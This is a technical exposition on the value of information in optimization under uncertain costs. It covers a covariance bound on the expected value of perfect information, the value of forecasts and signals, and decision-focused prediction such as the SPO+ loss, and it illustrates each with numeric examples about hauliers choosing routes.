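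This derivation does not require the decision to change smoothly. In a linear programme, x(c_s) jumps whenever the costs cross from one cone of optimality into another, and g is piecewise constant. Aldridge relates the supergradient step to the envelope theorem, which gives the slope of an optimal value in terms of the optimal choice. Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, showed that the usual formula holds wherever the value function is differentiable, whatever the set of choices.

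### The covariance profile

Aldridge calls the integrand the covariance profile:

γ(s) = −Cov(c_s, x(c_s))/s = −E[(c − μ)·x(c_s)].

The profile γ(s) never falls as s rises, because g does not increase with s in any scenario. If the planner uses x(μ) at s = 0, the profile starts at zero, because a fixed decision has no covariance with the costs. It ends at γ(1) = −Cov(c, x(c)). The gap is the average value of the profile, so it cannot exceed γ(1), which proves the covariance bound a second time.

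If the uncertainty were a fraction t of its actual size, the gap would be the integral of γ from 0 to t, so the profile γ is the rate at which the gap grows as the uncertainty is scaled up. For the haulier, route B costs 11 − 5s or 11 + 5s at scale s. Up to s = 0.2, B is never cheaper than A, so the profile is zero. From s = 0.2 to s = 1, the haulier uses B on clear days and the profile is 2.5, so the gap is 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.

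The profile rises gradually for the contractor, whose job has a cost uniformly distributed between −2 and 1. Let Δ be the deviation of the cost from its mean of −½. The scaled cost is −½ + sΔ, and the contractor accepts the job when this is negative, which means Δ < 1/(2s). As shown earlier, the contractor never rejects the job when s is at most 1/3. For larger s,

γ(s) = −∫ Δ/3 dΔ from −3/2 to 1/(2s) = 3/8 − 1/(24s²).

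At s = 1 this equals 1/3, which is the covariance bound. Integrating from s = 1/3 to s = 1 gives the gap, ¼ − 1/12 = 1/6.

| Share of the uncertainty, s | Profile γ(s) | Gap at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.208 | 0.021 |
| 3/4 | 0.301 | 0.087 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.167 |

### The ratio and the stability margin

Aldridge uses two numbers to describe the shape of the profile. One is the ratio of the gap to the negative covariance, which lies between 0 and 1. The other is the decision-stability margin s*, the largest share of the uncertainty at which the profile is still zero. The profile is zero below s* and at most γ(1) above it, so

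gap ≤ (1 − s*) × (−Cov(c, x(c))).

| Example | −Cov | Gap | Ratio | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route B costs 5 or 15, a tie with A | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Route B costs 6 or 16 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Contractor | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| Dairy, feed prices 0.5 or 3.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

A high ratio means that small changes in the costs are enough to switch the decision, and a low ratio means that it takes large ones. The dairy keeps to its mixed ration until the price deviations reach two thirds of their actual size, then buys four kilos of whichever feed is cheaper. For the contractor, a late start followed by a fast rise happens to produce a ratio of one half.

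With a linear objective, the ratio is 1 when the informed planner uses only decisions that tie for the lowest cost at the mean costs. The first row of the table is an example, and it contradicts a remark in Aldridge's paper that, for linear problems, the covariance strictly exceeds the gap whenever the gap is positive.

A planner can find a lower bound on the margin from distances alone. If the costs are never further than r from their mean, and x(μ) stays optimal for all costs less than r′ from the mean, the margin is at least the smaller of r′/r and 1. For the dairy, the nearest boundary of the cone is 1.26 from the mean prices and the possible prices are 2.12 away, which guarantees a margin of 0.60. The actual margin is higher, at 0.67, because the prices don't deviate in the direction of the nearest boundary.

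The margin is less informative for normal costs. Some deviations are always large enough to switch the decision, so the margin is usually zero. For a yes-or-no project whose mean cost is D standard deviations from the point of indifference, the profile is

γ(s) = σφ(D/s),

where φ is the standard normal density. It is positive for every s above zero, but extremely small at first when D is large. The ratio is 1 at D = 0, 0.34 at D = 1 and 0.16 at D = 2. In the last case the covariance bound is more than six times the gap, so a planner whose decision is already fairly safe learns little from it.

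### When the gap is half the covariance

Suppose the optimal decision is an affine function of the costs, x(c) = Ac + b, for every c in the convex hull of the possible costs. Then

x(c_s) = x(μ) + sA(c − μ).

The fixed part, x(μ), contributes nothing to the covariance, so

γ(s) = −s·E[(c − μ)·A(c − μ)] = s·γ(1).

This profile is a straight line from zero, and its average height is half its final height. Therefore

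gap = −½Cov(c, x(c)) = −½tr(AΣ).

The result holds for any distribution with finite variances, however skewed or irregular.

The workshop's output equals the selling price, so its decision rule is affine. With a price of 2 or 6, the variance is 4, the negative of the covariance is 4 and the gap is 2. More generally, for a quadratic problem without constraints, A = −Q⁻¹/λ, and the theorem gives the earlier formula tr(Q⁻¹Σ)/(2λ).

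Equality constraints leave the rule affine. The standard example is Markowitz's portfolio problem, in which an investor divides a fixed budget between assets and may hold negative amounts by selling short. Suppose there are two assets with independent costs of variance σ², the holdings must add up to 1, and the known cost is ½(x₁² + x₂²). The best holding of the first asset is ½ + (c₂ − c₁)/2. The gap is σ²/2, compared with σ² without the budget constraint. The budget prevents the investor from responding when both costs rise or fall together, so the holdings depend only on the difference between the costs.

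A ban on short sales makes the decision rule piecewise affine, with a kink wherever a holding reaches zero. The gap is then generally no longer half the covariance.

Aldridge lists ridge regression and generalised least squares as statistical problems with affine rules, because their fitted coefficients are linear in the observed responses.

### Why a linear objective rules out gradual adjustment

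In a purely linear problem, if the costs can vary in every direction and the optimal rule is affine, then the rule must be constant and the gap zero. The half-covariance theorem therefore gives a planner no new information about such problems.

To prove this, fix a cost vector c in the interior of the convex hull and consider the objective value c·x(c′) as c′ varies. It is lowest at c′ = c, because x(c) is optimal at c and every x(c′) is feasible. But if x(c′) = Ac′ + b, the objective value is an affine function of c′, and an affine function can have a minimum at an interior point only if it is constant. So c·Ac′ does not depend on c′, and therefore Aᵀc = 0. This is true for every c in the interior, and these vectors span the whole space, so A = 0.

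The optimal decision in a linear programme can therefore change with costs only by jumping or, when X has a curved edge, by moving along that edge as a non-affine function of the costs. Aldridge proves the same result by comparing two expressions for the slope of v.

### The correction

In May 2026 Aldridge published the simpler claim that regret equals the whole negative covariance, apart from a residual that vanishes when the decision rule is affine. The September 2026 revision still equates the two for quadratic problems with no constraints or only equality constraints.

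As noted earlier, the formula leaves out the known cost h(x), because Aldridge defined regret in that paper as μ·x(μ) − E[c·x(c)]. The November paper puts the missing term back:

gap = −Cov(c, x(c)) − R − H,

where R = μ·(E[x(c)] − x(μ)) and H = E[h(x(c))] − h(x(μ)). An affine rule makes R zero, because the average decision is then the decision at the average costs. It does not make H zero. In quadratic problems H is half the negative covariance.

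For the workshop, H is the extra cost of varying output. Making 2 units on some days and 6 on others costs 10 on average, compared with 8 for making 4 units every day. The earlier calculation left out this difference of 2, which made information appear to be worth 4.

An earlier version also claimed that the whole covariance was exact for linear programmes with continuously distributed costs, on the grounds that the optimal decision is constant inside each cone and the costs land on a boundary with probability zero. However, the decision differs between cones, and those differences produce the covariance. In the September revision Aldridge used the contractor's job as a counterexample, although a sign error there makes the gap ½ instead of 1/6.

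The revision compares the covariance formula with stock-market data for 2015 to 2024. For each month, Aldridge formed 100 portfolios of 50 stocks, drawn from 4,487 US companies, and used the formula to forecast the following month's regret. In aggregate, the realised regret approached the forecast over time. This agreement is not evidence that the formula measures the EVPI, because the paper's definition of regret omits the quadratic term.

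### Seven problems and eight distributions

In the November paper, Aldridge tested the identity on seven kinds of problem. Six had 10 uncertain costs, and the seventh, finding the shortest path across a 5-by-5 grid, had 40. Aldridge combined each problem with eight cost distributions, including correlated normal, log-normal, Poisson and two-point, and used 20,000 draws for each combination.

| Problem | Ratio of gap to negative covariance |
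|---|---|
| Quadratic, no constraints | 0.500 |
| Quadratic, fixed budget | 0.500 |
| Quadratic, fixed budget and no short sales | 0.550–0.705 |
| Linear, simplex | 0.410–0.791 |
| Linear, box | 0.989–0.995 |
| Linear, polytope with up to 40 corners | 0.384–0.719 |
| Shortest path | 0.383–0.760 |

The two problems with affine rules gave a ratio of 0.500 for every distribution, as the theorem requires. In the box problem, the planner makes ten separate choices and is indifferent in each when the costs equal their means, so the exact ratio is 1. The tests gave about 0.99 because the average of 20,000 draws differs slightly from the true mean.

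The covariance bound held in all 56 combinations. In the simplex, polytope and shortest-path problems, the negative of the covariance was 1.3 to 2.6 times the gap. The ratio can be much lower in other problems, such as a yes-or-no project with a normally distributed cost. Aldridge acknowledges that there is no sharp bound on the ratio for a given class of problem.

Aldridge computed the integral by evaluating the profile at 48 values of s. The largest error was about 1%, for a two-point distribution whose profile has a few large steps. With 400 values, it fell to 0.07%. The tests treat the 20,000 draws as the whole distribution, so they check the algebra and the numerical integration but not sampling error. The derivation also works when the path starts from a forecast of the costs instead of their mean, and Aldridge tests that version on a forecasting benchmark.

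### What the calculation costs and what it explains

The identity is usually a slow way to compute the gap. With n draws, the covariance alone needs n optimisations, one fewer than the plug-in estimator, and gives only an upper bound. The integral needs nK + n + 1 optimisations if the planner evaluates the profile at K values of s. For 20,000 draws and 48 values, that is 980,001 optimisations, compared with 20,001 for the plug-in estimator. But if the rule is affine, the planner can calculate the gap from the covariance matrix of the costs without any optimisation.

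Before the revision, Aldridge suggested that computing the covariance would be more than 25,000 times faster in a typical case for a planner with an archive of past costs and decisions. But the formula requires the decisions that were optimal for the realised costs, whereas a trading desk's records contain decisions that traders made before they knew those costs. If the archive contains the optimal decisions, multiplying them by the costs gives every v(cᵢ), so the plug-in estimator needs only one new optimisation.

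The additional optimisations do help to check the solver. In every scenario the profile must never fall as s rises, so a fall means that the solver has returned a suboptimal decision.

The planner can also split the gap between activities, because the covariance is a sum with one term for each activity. For the haulier, route A's cost never varies, so the whole gap of 2 comes from route B.

An activity's contribution to the gap does not measure its worth to the informed planner. Suppose one road costs 1 on clear days and 21 on congested days, another costs 6 and 16, and the two kinds of day are equally likely. The informed haulier takes the first road on clear days and the second on congested days, paying 8.5 on average instead of 11, so the gap is 2.5. The first road contributes 5 to the gap and the second contributes −2.5, because the haulier uses the second road only when it is expensive.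 Without the second road, however, the haulier would have no choice and the gap would be zero.

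## What partial information and forecasts are worth

Planners can seldom get perfect information. They may instead have a traffic forecast that is sometimes wrong, a survey that covers only some of the costs, or data such as the weather and the day of the week, from which a statistical model predicts the costs. Each of these is a signal, something related to the costs that the planner observes before deciding. When the objective is linear and the feasible set is fixed, the value of a signal is also a Jensen gap, computed from the average costs given the signal instead of the actual costs.

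### The value of a signal

Let Y be the signal, and let m(Y) = E[c|Y] be the average cost vector given what the planner has observed. The expected cost of a decision x is then m(Y)·x, so the best decision has an expected cost of v(m(Y)). The value of the signal is the average saving:

value of Y = v(μ) − E[v(m(Y))].

This value is never negative and never exceeds the EVPI. The average of m(Y) over all signals is μ, so Jensen's inequality gives E[v(m(Y))] ≤ v(μ). The inequality also applies to the costs that remain possible after a particular signal, which gives E[v(c)|Y] ≤ v(m(Y)). Averaging over the signals then gives WS ≤ E[v(m(Y))]. The EVPI therefore splits into two nonnegative parts:

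EVPI = (v(μ) − E[v(m(Y))]) + (E[v(m(Y))] − WS).

The first part is the value of the signal. The second is what perfect information would still be worth to a planner who already has the signal.

The haulier's route A costs 10, and route B costs 6 or 16 with equal probability. Suppose a forecast of B's traffic is right 80% of the time, on clear and congested days alike. After a forecast of clear roads, B costs 0.8·6 + 0.2·16 = 8 on average, so the haulier takes it. After a forecast of congestion, B costs 14 on average, so the haulier takes A. The forecast lowers the average cost from 10 to 9, so it is worth 1, while perfect information would be worth 2.

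If the forecast is right with probability q, B costs 16 − 10q on average after a forecast of clear roads. This is below 10 only if q is above 0.6, and the forecast is then worth 5q − 3. A forecast that is right 60% of the time is therefore worth nothing, even though it is more accurate than a coin toss. If B cost 5 or 15 instead, the routes would have the same average cost and the forecast would be worth 5q − 2.5, so any accuracy above 50% would give it some value.

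De Lara and Gossner give a general upper bound on the value of a signal. Consider the set of beliefs at which every decision that was optimal before the signal remains optimal. The signal's value is at most a constant times the average distance from the updated beliefs to this set. For the haulier, the set contains every probability of clear roads up to 60%, and the constant is 10, the difference between B's two costs. Half of the time, the 80% forecast raises the probability of clear roads to 80%, which is 0.2 above the set's upper limit. The bound is therefore 10 × 0.2 × ½ = 1, which equals the forecast's actual value.

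### When the values of separate facts do not add up

Suppose a haulier must choose between two roads, each of which costs 8 or 12 with equal probability, independently of the other. Without information, the haulier pays 10 on average. A haulier who learns the first road's cost takes that road if it costs 8 and the other if it costs 12, and pays ½·8 + ½·10 = 9 on average. Learning both costs also gives an average of 9, because the cheaper road costs 8 with probability ¾ and 12 otherwise. Learning one cost is worth 1, and so is learning both. The second cost adds no value because 8 is the lowest possible cost and 12 the highest, so the first road's cost is enough to identify a cheapest road.

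Two pieces of information can also be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Suppose a project has two cost items, each −1 or 3 independently and with equal probability, where a negative cost is a profit. The expected total is 2, so the planner rejects the project. If the planner learns that one item is −1, the expected total falls to zero, which is still no reason to accept. Learning only one item is therefore worth nothing. A planner who learns both accepts when the total is −2, which happens a quarter of the time, so learning both is worth 0.5.

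Economists call two facts substitutes if knowing one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. The same two facts can be substitutes in one decision and complements in another. The lorry would face the same choice as the project if it had to either travel both roads or take a ferry for 18, since each road's cost minus 9, half the ferry fare, is −1 or 3.

| What the haulier learns | Value when choosing one road | Value when choosing both roads or the ferry |
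|---|---|---|
| One road's cost | 1 | 0 |
| Both costs | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only the sum of the costs | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only the difference | 1 | 0 |

*Informational Substitutes* (2017) objects to a 2013 definition under which two signals are substitutes only if they are substitutes in every decision problem. Whether two weather observations are substitutes, for example, depends on the decision. Some components of a signal can also be substitutes for another seller's information while others are complements, so a seller can change whether the whole signal is a substitute or a complement by withholding a component.

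A planner who values complementary pieces of information one at a time will buy too little. If it costs 0.20 to investigate each of the project's two cost items, neither is worth investigating alone, but investigating both gives a net gain of 0.10. Investigating them in sequence is better still, because the planner investigates the second item only if the first turns out to be −1. This reduces the average outlay from 0.40 to 0.30 and raises the net gain to 0.20.

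### Comparing signals without knowing the decision

Blackwell's ordering, from papers of 1951 and 1953, ranks one signal above another if every planner would prefer it, for any initial beliefs and any set of options. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when adding random noise to the higher-ranked signal can produce the lower-ranked one. For example, reversing one report in eight at random turns a forecast that is right 90% of the time into one that is right 80% of the time. For planners with linear costs, the better signal's conditional means m(Y) are a mean-preserving spread of the other's, so the better signal's value is at least as high.

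Many pairs of signals have no such ranking. One such pair is the 80% forecast and an observer who confirms that B is clear on half of the clear days and otherwise reports nothing. After a confirmation, B costs 6. Without one, the probability that B is clear falls to one third, and B costs 12.67 on average.

| Cost of route A | Value of the 80% forecast | Value of the observer | Perfect information |
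|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 13 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

When A is cheap, the haulier should switch to B only if B is certain to be clear, and only the observer can provide that certainty. When A costs 13, the haulier uses B by default and should switch to A only after a strong warning of congestion, and the observer's silence is too weak a warning.

### Comparing decisions that use the same signals

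In *Making Information More Valuable*, Whitmeyer (2024) identifies which changes to a decision problem make every signal at least as valuable as before, whatever the initial beliefs. The planner's value function gives the highest expected payoff attainable at each belief. A change makes every signal at least as valuable exactly when the new value function minus the old one is convex. For a planner who minimises costs, the payoff is the negative of the cost.

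Let D be the new value function minus the old one. A signal's value changes by the average of D at the updated beliefs, minus D at the initial belief. If D is convex, Jensen's inequality makes this change nonnegative. If D is not convex, there are two beliefs with a point between them where the graph of D lies above the straight line joining its values at those beliefs. A signal that moves the planner from that point to one of the two beliefs loses value.

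The condition helps predict how a new option changes the value of information. In Whitmeyer's example, a doctor treating a hand that may have a sprain, a simple break or a displaced break can do nothing or apply a cast. Adding surgery, which is best only when the doctor is confident of a displaced break, never makes a test less valuable. Adding a conservative course of exercises can make a test less valuable, because exercises become the best choice in some cases where the doctor is uncertain and previously had to choose between a cast and nothing.

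Adding a route can have the same two effects for the haulier. A risky route that costs 2 on clear days and 40 on congested ones is best only when the probability of clear roads is above 86%. It replaces only B, and only over part of the range where B was best, so no forecast loses value, and the value of perfect information rises from 2 to 4. A compromise route that costs 8 on clear days and 11 on congested ones replaces A over part of A's range and B over part of B's. It lowers the haulier's average cost without information to 9.50, and the value of the 80% forecast falls from 1 to 0.50.

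Removing options cannot make all information more valuable unless either the removed options or the remaining ones were never worth using. Closing the compromise route restores the value of the 80% forecast. But suppose the probability of clear roads is initially one third, and a forecast moves it to one sixth or one half with equal probability. That forecast is worth 0.25 with the compromise route open. It is worth nothing with the route closed, because the haulier would take A whatever the forecast.

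### Deciding from predicted costs

In practice the signal is often a set of features, such as the time of day, the weather and recent prices. The planner uses them to predict the costs and then solves the problem as if the prediction ĉ were correct. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, point out that with a linear objective the planner needs to predict only the conditional mean m(Y). A forecast of the whole distribution would lead to the same decision, but the planner would need it to calculate the value of further information.

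They measure the quality of a prediction by the regret it causes:

loss(ĉ, c) = c·x(ĉ) − v(c).

The loss from a prediction is the true cost of the decision that looked best under it, minus the lowest cost attainable. Suppose a haulier knows that route A costs 10, and route B turns out to cost 6 on a given day. Predictions of 1 and 11 for route B are both wrong by 5, so they score the same on a statistical measure such as squared error. But the first prediction leads the haulier to take B, with a loss of zero, while the second leads to A, with a loss of 4.

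Predicting zero for every cost makes all decisions tie. If the planner could break ties in hindsight, this useless prediction would have no loss. Elmachtoub and Grigas prevent this by assuming the planner picks the worst of the tied decisions.

The average loss of a predictor f has two parts. Once the features are known, x(f(Y)) is a fixed decision with an expected cost of m(Y)·x(f(Y)). Adding and subtracting v(m(Y)) gives

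average loss = (E[v(m(Y))] − WS) + E[m(Y)·x(f(Y)) − v(m(Y))].

*The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith, 2026) proves this decomposition. The first part is irreducible for a given set of features. It equals the EVPI minus the value of those features, so only better features can lower it. The second part is avoidable and is zero if the planner predicts the conditional mean.

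If the avoidable regret exceeds the value of the features, the planner does better by ignoring them. Suppose the forecast of B's traffic is right only 55% of the time, but the haulier trusts it completely. When the forecast is for clear roads, the haulier takes B, which costs 10.50 on average, instead of A, which costs 10. This raises the average cost over all days to 10.25. The average loss is 2.25, of which 2 is irreducible because the forecast has no value, and 0.25 is avoidable regret from trusting it.

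### The shortest-path benchmark

Elmachtoub and Grigas test predictors on a 5-by-5 grid of junctions joined by 40 edges. The planner travels from the north-west corner to the south-east corner along one of 70 possible paths, moving only south or east. Five features, drawn from standard normal distributions, determine the average cost of each edge. For each edge, the simulation adds up a randomly chosen subset of the features, divides by √5 and adds 3. It raises the result to a power called the degree, adds 1, and multiplies by random noise.

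The degree controls how curved the relation between features and costs is. At degree 1, the average cost is a linear function of the features, so linear regression has the right form. At degree 8, intermediate results of 2, 3 and 4 are raised to the eighth power, giving 256, 6,561 and 65,536, and no straight line fits those values well.

Aldridge used this benchmark to test the covariance identity, with a million draws per setting and noise that multiplied each cost by a number between 0.5 and 1.5. One predictor was the true conditional mean, so all of its regret was irreducible. The other was a least-squares linear regression trained on 1,000 examples.

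| Degree | Regret, conditional mean | Regret, least squares | Avoidable share of the least-squares regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.89 | 3.92 | 1% |
| 2 | 6.37 | 6.54 | 3% |
| 4 | 37.51 | 49.08 | 24% |
| 6 | 383 | 720 | 47% |
| 8 | 5,462 | 14,849 | 63% |

Both regrets rise steeply partly because costs are much larger at high degrees, so comparing the regrets within a row is more informative than comparing them across rows. A better prediction model could save almost nothing at degree 1, but at degree 8 it could remove nearly two thirds of the regret without any new features.

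### Training a predictor for its decisions

A simple model that cannot fit the costs well everywhere can still be accurate where accuracy affects the decision. Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate this with 20 observations of two roads whose costs depend nonlinearly on one feature. The least-squares line for each road follows the data closely, but the two lines cross in the wrong place, so the planner picks the wrong road over a range of feature values. Lines chosen to minimise regret are far from the data but cross in the right place, and they lead to no wrong choices on the training data.

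Minimising the regret directly is difficult because it jumps wherever the decision changes. It includes the problem of minimising classification errors as a special case, which can be NP-hard. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore minimise an upper bound that is convex in the prediction, the SPO+ loss:

max { (c − 2ĉ)·x : x in X } + 2ĉ·x(c) − v(c).

Suppose route A costs 10 and route B costs 6 on a given day, and the model predicts A's cost correctly but predicts b for B. The SPO+ loss is zero for b up to 8 and equals 2b − 16 above that. At b = 9 the loss is 2, although the haulier still makes the right choice, so training pushes the prediction away from b = 10, where the decision would change. Liu and Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, note that linear or conic programming and stochastic gradient methods can minimise this loss efficiently.

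With unlimited data and a model that can take any form, least squares finds the conditional mean. SPO+ also does if the cost distribution is continuous and symmetric about its mean, and one decision is uniquely best at that mean. Without symmetry, SPO+ can fail. In one of Elmachtoub and Grigas's examples, two activities each cost 2 on average, so the planner should use neither, but the SPO+ loss is lowest at a prediction of zero for both, which makes all decisions tie.

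SPO+ can therefore have an advantage only when the model cannot fit the data. In the shortest-path tests, SPO+ and least squares performed about equally at degrees 1 and 2, with least squares slightly ahead when the costs were noisy. At higher degrees, SPO+ generally did best. Random forests, which can learn curved relations, matched it only with 5,000 training examples.

The regret caused by a prediction error shrinks faster than the error itself. Suppose the conditional mean of route B's cost is uniformly distributed between 6 and 16 across days, and the model overstates it by e. The haulier wrongly takes A when the true mean is between 10 − e and 10. This happens with probability 0.1e and adds e/2 to the cost on average, so the expected avoidable regret is 0.05e². Halving the error therefore cuts the regret by three quarters. Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues prove the corresponding result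 for linear programmes with any number of costs, provided the conditional means have a smooth density. Only errors that move the predicted costs across a boundary between two cones of optimality add to the regret.

They use this result to decide where to use a limited number of simulated price scenarios for a battery that buys and sells electricity over 24 hours. Their rule generates more scenarios where price variation could change the battery's schedule. It reduced regret by 30.8% compared with an equal allocation, averaged over 500 runs.

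*Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) trains a predictor to minimise the average of the worst regrets instead of the average of all regrets. The conditional mean cost is then no longer enough to determine the best choice. After an 80% forecast of clear roads, B costs 8 on average, but taking it leads to a regret of 6 on one day in five. The regret from taking A is never above 4, so a haulier who looks only at the worst tenth of outcomes prefers A. If B cost exactly 8 on every such day, its mean cost would be the same, but taking it would lead to no regret and the haulier would prefer B.

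*Decision-Focused On-Policy Learning for Contextual Linear Optimization with Partial Feedback* (2026) considers planners who do not observe every cost after each decision, such as a haulier who sees only the total bill for the route taken. Its method estimates the conditional mean from the accumulated bills and then trains the decision rule as if that estimate were correct. This adds some bias but can greatly reduce the variance of the training steps.

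### Choosing what to measure next

A planner who can measure only one cost at a time has to decide which to measure first. In *Information Collection for Linear Programs with Uncertain Objective Coefficients*, Ryzhov and Powell (2012) choose the measurement with the highest expected improvement in the optimal value, a rule they call the knowledge gradient. *A Data Collection Strategy for Estimation of Cost Coefficients* had used bounds on the value of information for a similar purpose in 1976.

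With normal beliefs and a fixed alternative, the earlier formula for a yes-or-no choice also gives the value of a measurement. Suppose the planner's uncertainty about a cost has standard deviation σ and the measurement error has standard deviation τ. One measurement then changes the planner's estimate by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ²/√(σ² + τ²), which replaces σ in the formula.

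For example, suppose route A costs 10 for certain, and routes B and C have expected costs of 11 and 13, with standard deviations of 5 and 8. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5, measuring B is worth 0.97 and measuring C is worth 1.47. The haulier should measure C first, even though it has the highest expected cost, because its cost is so uncertain that it could easily be the cheapest.

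Looking one measurement ahead can fail when facts are complements. For the project with two cost items, each item alone has a value of zero, so a planner following the rule would measure neither, although measuring their total would be worth the full 0.5. *Optimal Information Blending with Measurements in the L2 Sphere* studies measurements of this kind, in which a risk-averse planner chooses a weighted combination of the costs and observes it with noise. Finding the best weights is a nonconvex problem, and one of the paper's two strategies is to choose the weights that reduce the uncertainty most.

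Bennouna and colleagues ask which measurements are enough to find an optimal decision when the planner knows only a set of possible costs, without probabilities. Each measurement reveals c·q for a chosen vector q, and the planner must choose all the measurements in advance. Measuring every cost separately is always enough, but fewer measurements may be enough too. For the lorry that must travel both roads or take the ferry, the sum of the two road costs is enough. If each measurement can cover only one road, a plan fixed in advance needs both. A haulier who measures in sequence can stop if the first road costs 12, because the total is then at least 20 and the ferry is cheaper.
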